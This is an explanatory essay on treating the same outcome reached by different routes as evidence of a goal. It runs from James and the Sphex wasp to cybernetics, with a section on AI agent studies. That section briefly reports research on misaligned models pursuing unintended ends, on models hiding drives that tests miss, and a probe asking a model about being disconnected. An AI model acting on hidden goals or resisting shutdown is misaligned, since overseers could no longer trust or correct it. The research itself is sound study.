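# Reaching the same outcome by different routes as evidence that a system has a goal

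## What does it mean to reach the same end by different means?

People often explain behavior by naming a goal. They say that a dog scratches at the door because it wants to go out, or that a chess program gives up a rook in order to win. Philosophers, biologists and more recently AI researchers have asked what justifies such explanations. One of the oldest answers is based on how a system responds to obstacles. If it reaches the same outcome by a new route because the old one no longer works, that is some evidence that the outcome is its goal, whereas merely repeating the same action is not.

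In *The Principles of Psychology*, William James (1890) compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. Both take a straight path when nothing is in the way. If a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against it indefinitely and never travel round its edge. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs over it or finds a way round. The filings' path is fixed, and whether it leads to the magnet depends on accidents. With the lover, James wrote, "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely".

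James took the pursuit of ends by a choice of means to be the criterion of mind. A narrower question is when someone may say that a system has a goal, whether or not it is conscious.

### The terms

A *goal attribution* is a claim that a system pursues some end. People make such claims to explain or predict what the system does. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, the philosopher Samir Okasha (2022) gives their general form as "the goal of x is y", where x is a behaviour, a process or sometimes an organism, and y is an endpoint. For example, "she's gone out for milk" explains why a neighbour is walking down the street and predicts that she will come back with milk.

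The *end* is the outcome itself, milk in the fridge, regardless of how she gets it there. The *means*, or route, are the particular actions she takes to reach the end on one occasion, such as walking to the corner shop. A *perturbation* is a change in circumstances that would make the old actions fail to reach the end. The shop being shut on Sunday is a perturbation, because her usual walk would no longer get her milk, but a new colour on the shop's door is not. If she drives to the supermarket when the shop is shut, her behaviour shows *means-variability*, which means that her actions differ from one occasion to another in the way the changed circumstances require. Someone who takes a different street at random every morning does not show means-variability, because nothing about the streets requires the change. If there is milk in the fridge on Sunday as on other days, her behaviour shows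 *end-invariance*, the same outcome across changed circumstances.

*Output consistency* is a different property, which means producing the same action or answer each time. A doorbell has it, and so does a man who walks to the corner shop at seven every morning whether or not the shop is open.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which an AI agent (a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks by running code or operating other software) repeats one task several times under identical conditions. Outcome consistency is whether the agent succeeds every time or fails every time, and trajectory consistency is whether it takes similar steps each time. The outcome score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that always fails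 scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, so a high score does not show that the agent can reach the end at all.

They measure robustness separately, as the success rate after a change in conditions divided by the rate before it, capped at 1. Some of their changes are perturbations in the strict sense. For example, renaming a parameter that the agent has to pass to another program makes the old call fail. After other changes, such as asking the agent to "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", the old actions still work as well as before.

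### Four combinations

Means and ends can each stay fixed or vary, which gives four cases. In the table, "end" means only the outcome an observer has chosen to watch. The question is whether the system pursues that outcome.

| | End fixed | End varying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Means fixed** | A press that stamps coins from blanks that always arrive in the same position | Iron filings, which reach the magnet on a bare table and stop short of it when a card is in the way |
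| **Means varying** | Romeo, who reaches Juliet over the wall or round it | A dead leaf in a windy yard, which takes a new path with each gust and lands somewhere else each time |

The coin press produces the same outcome by fixed means only while nothing relevant changes. A perturbation is by definition a change that makes the old actions miss, so a system that can't vary its actions then fails to reach the outcome, as the filings do. For example, if the blanks arrive two centimetres to the left, the press misses them.

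Only Romeo's cell is the proposed evidence for a goal, because it is the only one where knowing the end improves prediction. The press can be predicted from its stroke, and adding that it aims at making coins doesn't improve the prediction. The magnet's pull likewise determines the filings' path, with or without the card. The leaf changes its movements all the time, but the wind accounts for each change and the movements don't share an outcome. Romeo's climbing and his walking round have little in common as movements, but they lead to the same end. Knowing that end therefore lets an observer say something about what Romeo will do at an obstacle that nobody has built yet, which a list of his past movements would not.

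Systems theorists call it equifinality when a system reaches the same final state from different starting points and by different paths. This is evidence that the system has a goal, but not proof, because some systems that do this probably don't have goals. For example, a marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom.

A system's place in the table also depends on which perturbations the observer tries. If someone opens a window in winter, a thermostat keeps the heater on longer, so the room stays warm. In *Math for AI Safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) considers wiring the thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead. The thermostat then runs the air conditioner more whenever the temperature drops, which makes the room even colder. The thermostat therefore belongs with Romeo if the observer only opens windows, but with the filings if the observer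 rewires it. Levine concludes that it pursues its target temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay fixed. An agent that kept succeeding after such rewirings would need a model of what each mechanism does.

The change can also be to the system's own body. James recounts a stock experiment of nineteenth-century physiology. An experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, and the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If that foot is amputated, the frog often wipes with its left foot instead. The physiologists Pflüger and Lewes reasoned that if the acid set off the right leg the way a trigger fires its own barrel of a shotgun, the stump would just wave in the air, as it sometimes does, and the left leg would not move. Since the left leg often does move, they inferred a purpose. James doesn't say whether they were right, and in his next chapter he compares the regularity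 of the same defensive movements to that of a jumping-jack on a string. A headless frog passing the test might be evidence of purposes in the spinal cord or of a flaw in the test.

### A delivery robot and three corridors

Suppose a robot carries parcels through an office building. It starts each morning at a loading bay on the west side. Three corridors lead from there to the offices on the east side, and the middle one is the shortest. Every parcel so far has been for Ms Ito, in Room 12. An observer can watch the robot but cannot read its program.

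Each morning for ten working days, the robot goes down the middle corridor and leaves the parcel in Room 12. The observer can predict tomorrow's run with some confidence but still knows very little about why it happens. The robot may be replaying a stored list of movements, forty metres forward and then left, or following a strip of paint on the floor. It may be navigating to Room 12, or taking the parcel to Ms Ito, wherever her office is. All four hypotheses predict what the observer saw, so another ten days under the same conditions would not show which is correct.

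Then somebody stacks crates across the middle corridor. A robot that replays stored movements would keep driving into the crates, much as the filings press against the card. A robot that follows the paint would stop. This robot turns back, takes the north corridor and gets to Room 12 a minute late. The observer can reject the simple versions of both explanations, and has some reason to say that the robot's end is to reach Room 12.

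How much reason this gives us to think the robot has a goal depends on what other explanations remain. The programmer may have added one line telling it to reverse and go north if something blocks the way. To test this, the observer blocks the north corridor too, and the robot comes round by the south. A longer program could also produce this behavior, with a separate detour for each blockage. But that explanation gets longer with every new obstacle the robot gets past, while the explanation that it is going to Room 12 stays the same length.

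The test with the crates leaves open which end the robot has. Room 12 and Ms Ito are both *candidate ends*, outcomes that an observer might name as the goal, and so far they have coincided. To separate them, an observer could clear the corridors, move Ms Ito to Room 30 and put the new room number on her parcels. If the robot still goes to Room 12, that suggests the room is its end. If it goes to Room 30, it was delivering either to Ms Ito or to whatever address is on the label, and a further test would be needed to distinguish the two. Blocking a corridor tests whether any end explains the behaviour, because it removes a route but keeps the destination, whereas moving the destination while every route is open tests which end it is.

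The last test can be misleading if nobody changed the label. A robot whose goal was to find Ms Ito would then also go to Room 12, because it would falsely believe she sits there. In Levine's example of the same problem, a drone whose map marks a highway as the delivery address will set the pizza down in traffic, even though nothing is wrong with its goal. To infer a system's goal from where it went, the observer has to know what information it had.

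### When is behaviour "the same"?

Whether the robot did the same thing as before on the morning of the crates depends on how we describe the run. The robot made a sequence of wheel turns it had never made before, but it also completed its eleventh delivery in a row to Room 12.

Ranganathan, Lee and Newell (2020) take the title of *Repetition Without Repetition* from the physiologist Nikolai Bernstein, who used the phrase for the way even well-learned human movements vary while achieving their result. They distinguish task stability, where the outcome varies little, from movement stability, where the movement itself varies little. A skilled performer can have high task stability with much less movement stability. In expert shooters, for instance, the shoulder and wrist compensate for each other, which steadies the hand. A tennis player can land the ball on the same spot with a forehand, a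 backhand or a running volley.

*Aiming accuracy in preferred and non-preferred limbs* quotes Bernstein's example of drawing a circle. People use quite different muscles to draw a small circle on paper and a large one on an upright blackboard, but they draw both about equally well. The psychologist Donald Hebb's concept of motor equivalence covers such cases. *Systems view on spatial planning and perception* explains that the term originally meant that different motor actions can achieve the same outcome.

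In an example of Donald Davidson's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* retells, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and alerts a burglar. Davidson counts this as one action under three descriptions, and the man acts intentionally only under the first two. If a burglar were there every night, the man would regularly alert him, but alerting him would still not be the man's end. Perturbations would show this, since the man would reach for a lamp if the bulb failed but would do nothing to alert a burglar who stood where no light could reach.

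So an observer has to decide how to describe the end before counting any two runs as the same. "Going down the middle corridor" is too narrow because it includes the route, so the robot's detour counts as a failure. "Finishing somewhere in the building" is too broad because the robot could hardly fail to do it. A usable description leaves out the route and names something that the system could fail to reach. Two usable descriptions can still lead to different conclusions. When the robot follows Ms Ito to Room 30, an observer who is watching for arrivals at Room 12 sees both the movements and the outcome change, as with the leaf. An observer who is watching for deliveries to Ms Ito sees the movements change while the outcome stays the same, as with Romeo.

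### Why people ask this about AI systems

People attribute goals to AI systems largely to predict what a system will do in situations where nobody has yet observed it. Levine observes that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. *From personas to intentions* aims to identify motivations that explain a model's behaviour in rare cases far from its training, since a model might pass its behavioural tests and still act on other drives in such cases. There is little agreement on how to make these attributions well. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, find no established method for doing it reliably, and Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that an objective measure is possible. The philosophers Friedman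 and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, suspect that even perfect access to a language model's internals would not settle whether it has desires, and that researchers will have to watch its behaviour across varied contexts. However, according to *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026), direct measurements of agents' consistency have almost exclusively run an agent repeatedly on an identical task, the condition under which the robot's observer learned least.

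## Why is repeating the same output weak evidence of a goal?

A little probability theory explains why more ordinary mornings would not have told the observer whether the delivery robot had a goal.

Take two hypotheses. On the first, the robot has a fixed response: something sets off the same movements each morning, wherever they lead. On the second, it pursues an end, and it uses the middle corridor because that is the shortest way there. Suppose both hypotheses give the usual run a probability of 0.95 on an ordinary morning, which leaves 0.05 for flat batteries and other mishaps. By Bayes' rule, an observation changes the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they give it:

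odds after = odds before × P(observation, if it pursues an end) / P(observation, if its response is fixed)

For an ordinary morning the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.95, or 1. An observer who started with odds of 1 to 4 that the system is pursuing a goal would still have odds of 1 to 4 after ten or a thousand such mornings.

Now suppose crates block the robot's usual route. Suppose also that a robot with a goal would find another way to its destination with probability 0.8, while a robot with a fixed response would get there with probability 0.05, by luck or because it happens to have a suitable detour built in. If the robot arrives, that single success multiplies the observer's odds that it has a goal by 0.8/0.05 = 16. The odds rise from 1:4 to 4:1, which raises the probability from 20% to 80%.

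| What the observer sees | Probability if the response is fixed | Probability if it pursues an end | The odds on an end change by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The usual run, nothing changed | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| The end reached, usual route blocked | 0.05 | 0.8 | 16 |
| The end missed, usual route blocked | 0.95 | 0.2 | about 0.21 |

If the robot fails to get past the crates, the odds that its goal is to reach Room 12 fall by a factor of almost five. A failure changes the odds less than a success does, because a robot can have that goal and still not find a way around the crates.

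These numbers are illustrative, and the factor of 16 depends mostly on the 0.05. An observer who thinks programmers often build in detours might give the fixed response a 0.4 chance of success, and then the same arrival would only double the odds that the system has a goal.

Repetition does count against a third hypothesis, that the robot picks one of the three corridors at random. A robot choosing at random would take the middle corridor with probability one third each morning, so ten middle-corridor runs favour either of the other hypotheses over random choice by a factor of about 35,000. The observer can be nearly certain that something regular produces the behaviour, but regularity is weak evidence of a goal because things without goals, such as clocks, also behave regularly.

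Exact repetition can even count slightly against a goal. Small things change from day to day in any building, and a system with a goal has some reason to adjust to them. If a system with a fixed response repeats the usual run with probability 0.99 each time, and a system with a goal does so with probability 0.95, then seventeen repeats in a row roughly halve the odds that the system has a goal.

### When can the factors be multiplied?

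To multiply by 16 again after a second blockage, the observer has to assume that the results are independent given each hypothesis. This means that once we know which hypothesis is true, the result at one blockage doesn't change the probability of success at the next. Two successes then multiply the odds by 256, which turns odds of 1 to 4 into 64 to 1.

The assumption that successes are independent fails easily. Suppose one in twenty fixed-response robots has a stored detour that always gets it past crates in the middle corridor, and the other nineteen never get past them. The first success still has a probability of 0.05. But a fixed-response robot that succeeds on Monday must have the detour, so it will succeed again on Tuesday. Two successes therefore have a probability of 0.05 if the response is fixed and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if the robot pursues a goal. The ratio is 12.8, down from 16 after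 Monday alone.

Testing the robot twice with the same crates only shows it repeating itself. The observer learns more from a different obstacle, such as a locked door. Even then, the results may not be fully independent, since a programmer who planned for crates may also have planned for doors.

### The wasp that supposedly never learns

The standard illustration of a fixed response is a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. She paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow as food for her young and leaves it at the entrance. She goes inside briefly, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. In a popular book from 1963, the engineer D. E. Wooldridge wrote that if somebody moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in again without it. He reported that on one occasion this happened forty times. Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made the passage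 famous in cognitive science, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical.

If the story is right, it fits the first hypothesis well. The wasp seemed to be trying to get a cricket into the burrow, until a small change showed that she was only going through a sequence of steps.

*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to its origins and finds that the evidence was always mixed. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported the forty repeats in 1879, and he got the same result with every wasp he tried in the first colony he tested. In a second colony of the same species, the wasps stopped repeating themselves after a few rounds and dragged the cricket straight in. The wasps in a third place repeated themselves every time. Wooldridge's probable source, a textbook by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, gives Fabre's forty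 repeats and, in the same paragraph, an opposite result that Wooldridge left out. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a wasp that gave up the extra visit on the fifth trial one day and after four removals the next.

Later experiments also gave mixed results. The ethologist Baerends got up to twenty repeats from wasps of a related species before they changed their behaviour. Teschner got no more than three or four from another species. The most careful test that Keijzer found is Jane Brockmann's, published in 1985. She tested 31 wasps, placing the prey in fifteen wrong positions in random order, two to eight centimetres from the entrance. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times. Ten broke the loop by pulling the prey in directly, five gave up searching for it, and four did not finish for other reasons.

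Even the wasps that kept repeating may have had some use for the visit. Teschner noticed that some wasps go into the burrow to turn round, so they can come out head first and grab the prey. Brockmann thought putting the prey back in position was almost certainly adaptive, because prey that a wasp pulls in backwards easily gets stuck. If so, the observer was wrong to assume that a wasp trying to get the cricket in would skip the visit. Repeating an action after a change counts against a goal only if the action is no longer a good way to reach that goal.

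Forty repeats by one wasp are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the trials are far from independent. A wasp that can't skip the visit on the first trial probably can't on the fortieth either. We would learn more from testing ten wasps from different colonies than from testing one wasp forty times.

Brockmann's twelve stubborn wasps also showed some flexibility. To repeat the visit fifteen times, each had to find her prey in fifteen different places and bring it back to the entrance, varying her movements as needed. The same behaviour therefore looks flexible to an observer who watches for prey at the entrance, but looks like a loop to one who watches for prey in the burrow.

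Keijzer suggests two reasons why people kept telling the story without checking it. First, the story suits both those who think human minds differ in kind from insect mechanisms and those who think human minds are mechanisms too. Second, people sort things into agents and non-agents almost automatically, and they move the wasp from agent to non-agent as soon as an experimenter controls her. His paper shows that a vivid case of repetition persuaded many people of a general claim about insects that the experiments didn't support, but it doesn't show that these wasps have goals.

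### Do AI models fail in the same way each time?

Researchers have used repetition to study goals in AI systems as well, mainly by looking at mistakes. In the classic worry about misaligned AI, a model competently pursues an end that its makers did not intend. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the errors of current models look like that or are closer to random. They ran a fixed model many times on the same task, usually about thirty, and split its error into two parts:

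error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result lies from the correct one. Variance is how much the individual runs scatter around that average. Their main measure, *error-incoherence*, is the share of the error that comes from scatter:

error-incoherence = variance / error

It runs from 0, when the model makes the same error every time, to 1, when its errors have no consistent direction.

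For example, they scored AI agents on SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in a real program. Each task comes with unit tests, small checks that the repaired code should pass. For each test, they calculated the share of runs that passed. Bias² is the average of (1 − share)² over the tests, and the variance is the average of share × (1 − share).

For example, take a task with four tests. One agent fails the last test in every run and passes the other three. Its bias² is 0.25 and its variance is 0, so its error-incoherence is 0. A second agent also fails one test per run, but it fails each of the four equally often. Each test passes in three quarters of its runs, so its bias² is 0.0625, its variance is 0.1875 and its error-incoherence is 0.75. Both agents have the same total error, 0.25, and neither ever fixes the bug completely.

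The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025. Some comparisons of model size also used the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The tasks included SWE-bench; two multiple-choice tests, GPQA (hard science questions) and MMLU (general knowledge); and questions about how a model would behave in safety-relevant situations, such as being shut down. On the multiple-choice tests, the researchers also varied the worked examples that came before each question, using ten sets with three runs each, while keeping the question and its correct answer the same.

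The clearest result is that error-incoherence was higher on all these tasks when models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this. Hägele and colleagues therefore also compared runs on the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but the longer runs had much higher error-incoherence. However, giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

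The relation between model size and error consistency is mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and their remaining errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend is noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 did not show the rise on the hardest MMLU questions.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models ended up closer to the lowest point, but bias fell faster than variance as model size increased. The researchers interpret this as the models learning the correct target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

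In one of their examples, they asked Sonnet 4 a multiple-choice question about being disconnected, and it switched between two options from run to run. They chose the example because its variance was among the highest in the set, so it isn't typical. But two observers who had each seen only one run might have disagreed about whether the model wanted to avoid disconnection.

From this they predict that when capable AI systems fail at long tasks, the failures will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They add that models may still consistently pursue a bad goal if their training rewarded it.

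### Would a rock count as coherent?

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM (2026) objected that the measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. A rock scores as fully coherent, as does a broken model that gives the same answer to every question. But a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 scores as almost completely incoherent, although it hardly ever errs. RobertM saw no reason to expect that such a model couldn't pursue goals against human interests.

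One of the study's authors partly agreed in a comment on RobertM's post. The author said that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had studied. They had not studied how few errors a model makes or whether its errors within a single run agree with one another, which are separate matters. The authors also accept that the broken model scores as coherent. They answer that a rock has no score until someone defines what it was supposed to produce.

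The wording of *The Hot Mess of AI* also changed. Its abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, uses the term "incoherence" for models, while the later version uses "error-incoherence". The revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues describes the relation between model intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

Another commenter defended the study by saying that it's about highly capable systems, so how rocks score doesn't much matter. That defence is reasonable if the question is how capable models' errors divide up, but it helps less if someone wants to infer a goal from a low score. If a model makes the same mistake in thirty runs of the same task under unchanged circumstances, it may be pursuing a wrong end, or it may have learned a wrong formula and apply it every time. Both hypotheses predict thirty identical mistakes, so the factor is 1 again. RobertM similarly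 argues that the small models that imitated an optimiser missed the lowest point because they lacked the ability to reach it, not because they were aiming somewhere else.

A high error-incoherence score is also hard to interpret. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. The score therefore dropped, although the model had not changed. Another commenter noted that some games reward randomness. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose each move at random, so a perfect player's moves would look like noise to anyone who expected the same move each time.

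### One bug, three patches

Suppose a function that averages a list of numbers crashes when the list is empty, and the tests require it to return 0 instead. Someone asks an AI agent to fix it, running the agent three times from the same starting state, and each run produces a patch that works. The first patch checks for an empty list, the second lets the division fail and catches the error, and the third divides by the length of the list or by 1, whichever is larger.

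The agent's three patches are different pieces of code, but the outcome is the same because every test passes in every run. Comparing the text of the patches would make the agent look inconsistent. Hägele and colleagues score SWE-bench by the tests, so on their measure this agent has no error to divide up. Open-ended safety questions have no correct answer to measure from, so for those they turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how far the lists scattered. This scatter measures variation in outputs, so it can't show whether different answers would have led to the same result.

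The three patches are weak evidence of a goal, even if they are three routes to one end, because nothing in the circumstances required a different patch in the second run. A program that stores three patches and picks one at random would behave the same way. A hundred more runs would only show how often each patch comes up, which wouldn't help distinguish that program from a system with a goal.

To tell them apart, someone has to change the task. Suppose the program's maintainers replace the list with a stream of numbers that arrive one at a time, so the length isn't available in advance. All three old patches now fail because they rely on the length, and so does the program that picks from its store. An agent that is trying to get a correct average can count the numbers as they arrive and divide at the end. If it does, its success is evidence of a goal, as was the robot's arrival after the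 crates went up.

The experiment in *The Hot Mess of AI* that comes closest to such a change trained small models to imitate an optimiser. The researchers started each model from 4,096 different points and looked at where it finished. The models chose their steps without randomness, so the differences in where each model finished came from the starting points. The steps that lead to the lowest point from one start would miss it from another. But the training data also came from random starting points around the same lowest point, so the models had been trained on this kind of variation.

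An agent can do well on reruns of a task and badly on changed versions of it, or the other way round. Suppose one agent fixes the averaging bug in every run with the list but always fails with the stream, while another succeeds in 80% of runs with each. On the scores that Rabanser and colleagues use, the first agent gets 1 for outcome consistency and 0 for robustness, and the second gets 0.36 for outcome consistency and 1 for robustness. The second agent is less dependable on the original task, but its behaviour is much better evidence that it has the goal of producing a correct average.

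## What did cybernetics and systems theory mean by equifinality?

The word equifinality comes from embryology. In 1891 the German biologist Hans Driesch shook apart the cells of two-cell sea-urchin embryos. He expected each cell to grow into half a larva, because Wilhelm Roux had killed one cell of a two-cell frog embryo with a hot needle and the other had grown into half an embryo. Driesch instead got whole larvae that were smaller than usual. He also found that two fused embryos could grow into one large larva.

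Driesch concluded that no machine could do this, since half a machine does not work as a smaller whole one. He attributed the ability to a non-physical factor in living things, which he called entelechy. Ludwig von Bertalanffy, the Austrian biologist who founded general systems theory, kept the word equifinality but rejected that explanation. He argued that ordinary physical systems also reach the same final state from different starting points if they are open, meaning they exchange matter with their surroundings.

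### The same level from any start

A patient on a drip is a simple open system. Let x be the amount of a drug in the body, in milligrams. The drip adds a milligrams per hour, and the body removes the drug at a rate of b times whatever amount is present:

dx/dt = a − bx

The amount stops changing when the two flows are equal, which happens at x = a/b. With a = 10 and b = 2, that is 5 milligrams. Below 5 the drip adds more than the body removes, and above 5 the body removes more than the drip adds. The full solution, for a starting amount x₀, is

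x(t) = a/b + (x₀ − a/b)e^(−bt)

The starting amount appears only in the second term, which shrinks towards zero. A patient who starts with none of the drug has 4.3 milligrams after an hour and 4.99 after three. A patient who starts with an injection of 20 milligrams has 7.0 after an hour and 5.04 after three.

In a closed system, by contrast, the final state depends on how much material the system starts with. Suppose a sealed flask holds two chemicals that turn into each other at equal rates. The flask ends up with equal amounts of both, so if it starts with 10 grams in total, it ends with 5 grams of each, and if it starts with 20 grams, it ends with 10 grams of each.

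Not every open system is equifinal in this way. If dx/dt = x − x³, for example, x settles at 1 from any positive start and at −1 from any negative one. One physical example is still enough to refute the idea that equifinality requires entelechy, but it doesn't explain how a sea urchin develops. A larva has to form a gut and a skeleton in the right places, which is much harder than bringing one quantity to one level.

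The drip also compensates for only some changes. If a nurse doubles the rate to 20 milligrams per hour, the amount in the body settles at 10 milligrams instead of 5. A toilet cistern can compensate for a change in inflow. *The Engineering of Purpose* uses it to explain *negative feedback*, the control of behaviour by the difference between the present state and the goal. When the water level drops, a float drops with it and opens a valve. As the tank refills, the float rises and closes the valve. If the pressure in the supply pipe doubles, the tank fills faster, but the valve still closes at about the same water level.

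This difference is hard to see in the formula for the drip, because it can be rewritten as dx/dt = −b(x − a/b), which has the same form as a rule for correcting the distance from a target of 5. Here 5 is just the level at which the two flows balance, so it changes when either flow changes. In the cistern, the position of the float sets the level, and a change in the inflow does not alter that position.

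### How did Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow classify behaviour?

Negative feedback became a theory of purpose during the Second World War. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but the work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between the present state and an intended one. Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth turned this idea into a short paper that helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

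In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) looked only at how an object and its surroundings affect each other, not at what the object is made of. They counted any change of an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour, then subdivided behaviour four times.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first divides behaviour into active, where the object itself supplies the energy for what it does, and passive, where it does not. A thrown stone's behaviour is passive, and so is a soaring bird's, because the energy that carries the bird comes from the air.

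They then divided active behaviour into purposeful and purposeless. Behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful in this sense. A clock isn't, even though people build clocks for a purpose, because its hands aren't moving towards any particular final position. A gun isn't either, since someone can fire it at random.

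They admitted that this definition was vague, but they kept the concept because people are aware of their own voluntary actions, in which "what we select voluntarily is a specific purpose, not a specific movement". Someone who decides to drink from a glass of water doesn't command particular muscles to contract in a particular order. They also pointed out that stimulating the motor areas of the brain does not reproduce a voluntary act, and took this to mean that the stimulation sets off the output without the purpose. The result could also mean that a voluntary movement needs a more complicated pattern of stimulation than an electrode can deliver.

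Purposeful behaviour may or may not use feedback, in which signals from the goal correct an object's course while it is moving. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called only purposeful behaviour with feedback "teleological". People distrusted the word because they took it to mean that a future event causes an earlier one. Feedback avoids this problem because a torpedo, for example, is steered at each moment by its error at that moment.

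Their last division was between predictive and non-predictive feedback. An amoeba follows a source without anticipating where it will go, while a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. They called the cat's chase first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, since the thrower must predict the paths of both the target and the stone.

Feedback can also make an object miss. Suppose a torpedo's target is 8 degrees to the right. If each correction removes half of the error, the error shrinks to 4 degrees, then 2, then 1. If each correction is two and a half times the error, the torpedo overshoots by 12 degrees, then 18, then 27, on alternating sides. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the head. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more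 and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The researchers suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control this kind of feedback.

### Does all purpose need feedback?

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) states that "all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back", but the same paragraph describes purposeful behaviour without it. A snake strikes at a frog so fast that nothing it sees after it starts moving could change the movement in time. An engineer can set a machine to run into a lamp even though the machine can't detect light.

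One way to reconcile the two statements is to stress the qualification that signals from the goal are necessary "at some time". The snake gets a signal when it sees the frog before striking, though not during the strike. This reading works for the snake but not for the machine, because only the engineer who pointed the machine got a signal from the lamp.

The snake shows why the timing of a perturbation matters. If the frog sits further to the left, the snake strikes further to the left, so its movements vary from one strike to another. If the frog jumps after the strike has begun, the snake misses. An observer who moved the frog only during strikes would therefore find a fixed movement and miss the means-variability between strikes. A homing torpedo can adjust whether its target moves before or after launch.

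### What did Richard Taylor object to?

In October 1950, *Philosophy of Science* printed an objection by the philosopher Richard Taylor, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and Taylor's rejoinder. The reply, *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, lists what Taylor had attacked: their criteria for purpose, their definition of behaviour, their use of the word "correlation" and their statement that a system may reach a final condition. They remarked that he seemed to object to almost everything in the 1943 paper.

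Some of these objections concern how broad the definitions are. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, noted that if behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, a motionless object behaves whenever the things around it move. A boulder in a stream would count as behaving. He also pointed out that, in ordinary usage, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship. This is a very weak condition for a goal, because an object stands in some relation to something wherever it ends up.

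His more serious objection was that nobody can identify the goal of a lifeless object without tacitly referring to human purposes. On this view, people say a torpedo's goal is to hit a ship because they know why its builders made it.

Rosenblueth and Wiener answered that the builders' purposes are irrelevant. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes a passage in which they imagine a car following a man along a road to run him down, and ask what difference it makes to the analysis whether a person or a mechanism is steering. They held that such a machine has a goal of its own. The goal of a torpedo that homes in on sound is the source of the sound, and the goal of a mechanical dog chasing a rabbit is the rabbit.

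Wartime experience partly supports them. In the autumn of 1943, Allied ships began towing noise-makers to draw German acoustic torpedoes away from their propellers. A torpedo that followed a noise-maker was still correcting its course, but towards something its builders never wanted it to hit. An observer who knew nothing about the builders could have discovered what the torpedo was following by moving the noise-maker and watching the torpedo turn. So behaviour can reveal a goal that differs from the designer's. It would be harder to tell from behaviour alone whether the goal was to reach the source of the sound or, say, to make the sound equally loud in the torpedo's two microphones, because achieving one usually means achieving the other.

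In 1963 the philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out a further problem with their examples. Rózsahegyi (1969) discusses it in *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról*. In 1943 they had defined the goal as a final condition, but they also wrote that signals from the goal guide the behaviour. A final condition doesn't exist yet while the torpedo is moving, so it can't send signals. Scheffler concluded that on their account the goal must be the target object. But then a man searching his house for keys he left on a train has no goal, since there are no keys in the house to send him signals.

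Rózsahegyi thinks the target object is not enough to identify a machine's goal either. Rosenblueth and Wiener allowed for "negative" goals, such as avoiding light. A light-seeking machine and a light-avoiding one can respond to the same lamp, so their goals differ in the relation to the lamp that each tends to bring about. Rózsahegyi agrees that feedback sets a homing torpedo apart from an ordinary gun, but sides with Taylor on the builders, because their purposes explain why the machine seeks one relation rather than another. Those purposes are a good explanation of where the machine's goal came from, but an observer doesn't need to know them to predict what the torpedo will do when the noise-maker moves.

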